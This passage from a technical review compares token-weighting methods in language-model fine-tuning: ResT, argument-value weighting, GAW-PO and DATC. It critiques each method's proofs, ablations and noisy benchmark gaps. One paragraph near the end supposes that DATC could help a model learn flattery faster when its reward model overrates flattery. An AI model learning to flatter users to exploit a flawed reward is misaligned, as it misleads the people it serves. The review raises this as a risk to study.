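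Their mathematical argument concerns noise. If $\beta_t$ measures how much token $t$ can contribute to the variance of the gradient, the total variance is at most proportional to

$$\sum_t \beta_t\, w_t^2.$$

If the weights must average 1, this sum is smallest when $w_t$ is proportional to $1/\beta_t$. For two tokens with $\beta$ of 1 and 4, equal weights give a sum of 5, while weights of 1.6 and 0.4 give 3.2.

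But reducing noise doesn't necessarily speed up learning. A high-confidence token has a small gradient, so it contributes little noise but also little signal. If some tokens had a $\beta$ of exactly zero, the proof's weighting would give them all the weight, and the gradient would have no noise but also no signal. Lin and colleagues say the weights keep the estimate unbiased, but unequal weights generally change the average gradient.

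The reward gives a better reason for the method. Lin and colleagues split each dialogue into single steps and compare the model's call at each step with a reference call. The score depends on format, tool names, parameter names and exact parameter values. Reasoning affects the score only through the call it leads to. Weighting whole regions also has an advantage over weighting single tokens by inverse entropy. If the model assigns similar probabilities to two tools, ResT still gives that position a high weight because it is part of a tool name.

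During training, parameters and reasoning gain weight, format tags lose weight as the model learns the layout, and tool names keep the maximum weight. The table gives accuracy in percent on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Dr. GRPO and DAPO figures come from the conference presentation by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | ResT |
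|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.6 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 36.0 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.6 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 44.3 |

ResT's largest gain over GRPO, 8.8 points on Qwen3-4B, is misleading because GRPO training made that model worse. Dr. GRPO, also a uniform method, scored 7 points higher than GRPO on the same model. ResT beat the best uniform method for each model by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

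On a second benchmark, API-Bank, Lin and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Model | GRPO | ResT, constant weights | ResT, no gradient on reasoning | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.3 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 70.7 |

Constant weights did worse than GRPO on two of the three models. Training on the call alone did slightly worse than GRPO on all three, so the reasoning tokens seem worth training on even though the reward does not directly measure them.

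Another ablation casts doubt on how much these differences mean. ResT multiplies all rewards by a factor that shrinks as training proceeds. According to the published formulas, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this factor, so removing the factor should change almost nothing, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 6.5 points. If the code follows the formulas, gaps of several points can arise by chance. The benchmark has 597 questions, which alone gives each score a standard error of nearly two points.

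Putting more weight on confident tokens lowered entropy, which settled at about half of GRPO's level. The two methods ended with similar rewards. Low entropy may do less harm here than in mathematics, because each training step has a reference call to match and there are fewer strategies to lose.

### Three times the weight on argument values

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, study an even narrower role, that of argument values in tool calls. When someone orders gluten-free bread in Spanish, a model may choose the right tool but fill in the item in English, which makes the call fail. Only the tokens of the argument value are wrong, so they multiply the reward on those tokens by 1.5 or 3.

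They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish requests from a translated version of the Berkeley benchmark. The table gives the results for a weight of 3. The first measure is the share of calls whose arguments are in the right language, and the second is the share that match the whole reference call.

| Method | Right language, weight 1 | Right language, weight 3 | Full match, weight 1 | Full match, weight 3 |
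|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.0 | 77.7 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 71.1 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 25.9 |

The weighting helped GRPO a little but made PPO much worse. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the damage to PPO normalising advantages across a whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, but they don't test this explanation. Unlike ResT's weights, these also don't average 1 within a response, so tripling some of them makes the whole update larger, which may have hurt PPO more than GRPO.

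The gain for GRPO is smaller than the inconsistencies between the paper's tables. The percentages at a weight of 1 are consistent with a test set of 235 requests, so a 0.6-point increase in full matches is about one request. In another comparison, GRPO without token weights scores 81.2% and 66.9%, higher than the weighted run on both measures. PPO's full-match score without token weights is 45.4% in one table and 58.4% in two others. This uncertainty is too small to explain PPO's collapse, but it leaves unclear whether token weights help GRPO.

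More detailed rewards made a bigger difference than token weights. Replacing a coarse reward for the whole call with one that scores each argument separately raised GRPO from 61.3% to 74.0% on language and from 43.3% to 55.3% on full matches. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference calls reached 79.1% and 67.4%. It has an advantage when the right argument is known, because it gives every token its own target instead of spreading a single reward across them. But it also lowered English maths accuracy from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO's score hardly changed.

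### Preference pairs

For many requests, no program can check the answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead learns from pairs of existing responses, where people or another model have chosen the better one. It makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike the sampling-based reinforcement learning discussed so far, DPO doesn't have the model write new responses during training, and it uses no groups or advantages. It has a similar credit problem, though, because it pushes down the probability of every token in a rejected response, including the correct ones.

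Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, add a weight to each rejected token. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\bigg[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \sum_t w_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t)}\bigg]\bigg).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and every probability depends on the prompt and the preceding text. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

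The weight depends on whether punishing a token would interfere with learning the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues compute the inner product between the token's gradient and the gradient of the chosen response, and a second one with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. They take the larger value as the score $s_t$ and set

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right).$$

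If the two gradients point the same way, lowering the token's probability would also lower the chosen response's probability, so the token gets a low weight. The same coupling can make the updates from correct and wrong responses cancel in GRPO, but a preference pair has only one chosen and one rejected response.

The same word can get different weights in different places. In one rejected answer about chemistry, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong, a distinction that can't be made with a phrase list.

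The experiments used OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, with about 209,000 pairs, 11 benchmarks and three seeds. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% and DPO 41.0%, but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. In a second set of runs with the same learning rate for both, DPO's accuracy collapsed as $\beta$ fell to 0.002, while GAW-PO reached 47.8%, its best result with the main method.

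Every weight is below 1, so the method also weakens the total push against rejected responses. To separate this effect from the choice of tokens, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls with $\beta = 0.002$. One gave every rejected token the average weight, 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Test | GAW-PO | Uniform 0.489 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
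| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Uniform weights recovered much of the stability but finished 2.09 points behind GAW-PO. The loss function suggests that this stability comes from weighting the rejected response less than the chosen one. DPO's margin doesn't change if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 10, so training can make the chosen response less likely as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the same change reduces the margin by about 5, which increases the loss.

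The choice of tokens still helps, mainly in code. HumanEval+ accounts for more than half of the gap between GAW-PO and uniform weights, and the average gap over the other ten tests is 1.0 point. Rejected programs often contain a lot of correct code, which may explain why punishing tokens selectively helps. But the coding result is sensitive to small changes. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset's average gradient with two separate averages, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0%. With four averages, it returned to 75.6%.

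Random weights scored 3.36 points lower than GAW-PO, but they also added more noise because they ranged from 0 to 1, while GAW-PO's formula keeps its weights between 0.27 and 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would be a fairer control.

### Weights from a reward model

When no program checks the responses, reinforcement learning usually relies on a reward model, a network trained on human or machine preferences to score whole responses. Unlike a program, a reward model has gradients, which indicate how small changes to each token would affect its score. DATC, the method Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, turns these gradients into token weights for GRPO.

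The reward model's gradient gives an estimate of how much the score would change if a different token stood at a position. DATC combines these estimates with the model's probabilities into a score $d_t$, which predicts how the reward responds when training makes the sampled token more likely. In a choice between two tokens, if the sampled one has probability $p$ and the reward model rates it higher by $\Delta$, in units of the standard deviation of the reward, the method's formula reduces to

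$$d_t = 2p(1-p)^2\,\Delta.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, this is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0002 at a probability of 0.99. Like the forking value, the score is high only when the choice of token is uncertain and affects the outcome. A choice between synonyms scores near zero if the reward model rates them equally.

The weight in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{A d_u/\tau}},$$

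where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. They average 1, and the method caps the largest. In a good response, tokens that the reward model favours get more of the credit. In a bad one, tokens that it disfavours get more of the blame.

Hu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions and report higher mean scores than GRPO on all four measures. They also prove that the weights never lower the predicted gain in reward. The proof treats every position's logits as independent and predicts the gain from the reward model's gradient, so it doesn't show whether the responses improve. One of the four measures doesn't show this either, because it is the score from the reward model used in training.

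Token weighting may worsen the effect of errors in the reward model. For example, if the reward model scores flattery too highly, GRPO reinforces flattering responses whatever the token weights. DATC may also concentrate the credit on the flattering phrase, so the language model learns flattery faster.

The other kind of error affects only the gradient. A reward model is trained to score whole responses, which does not ensure that its gradient is right for each token. Suppose the gradient favours a phrase that has no effect on the score. If advantages of +1 and −1 are equally common, the pushes on the phrase cancel under uniform weights. But if DATC gives the phrase a weight of 1.5 in good responses and 0.5 in bad ones, the average push is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.5. Training then keeps reinforcing this useless phrase, much as HICRA's bonus does with planning phrases. The cap limits this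 effect, and because the weights are positive, no response can push a token in the opposite direction from its advantage.

### Known roles and guessed roles

With tool calls, the label on each token is reliable, so the only difficulty is choosing in advance how much weight to give each part. A tool name may determine whether the call succeeds, but once the model always gets it right, there is nothing left to learn from it. That may be why ResT's constant weights gave no consistent benefit. If the reward scores each part separately, a designer can avoid choosing weights by giving each part its own advantage instead of multiplying a shared one.

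In open-ended reasoning, a token's role has to be guessed, and HICRA and DATC base the guess partly on which token the model wrote. Their mistakes don't average out over more samples, because each mistake repeatedly pushes the model towards the same phrases. Weighting by guessed roles therefore needs stronger evidence than weighting by known ones, starting with a control that shuffles the weights across tokens.
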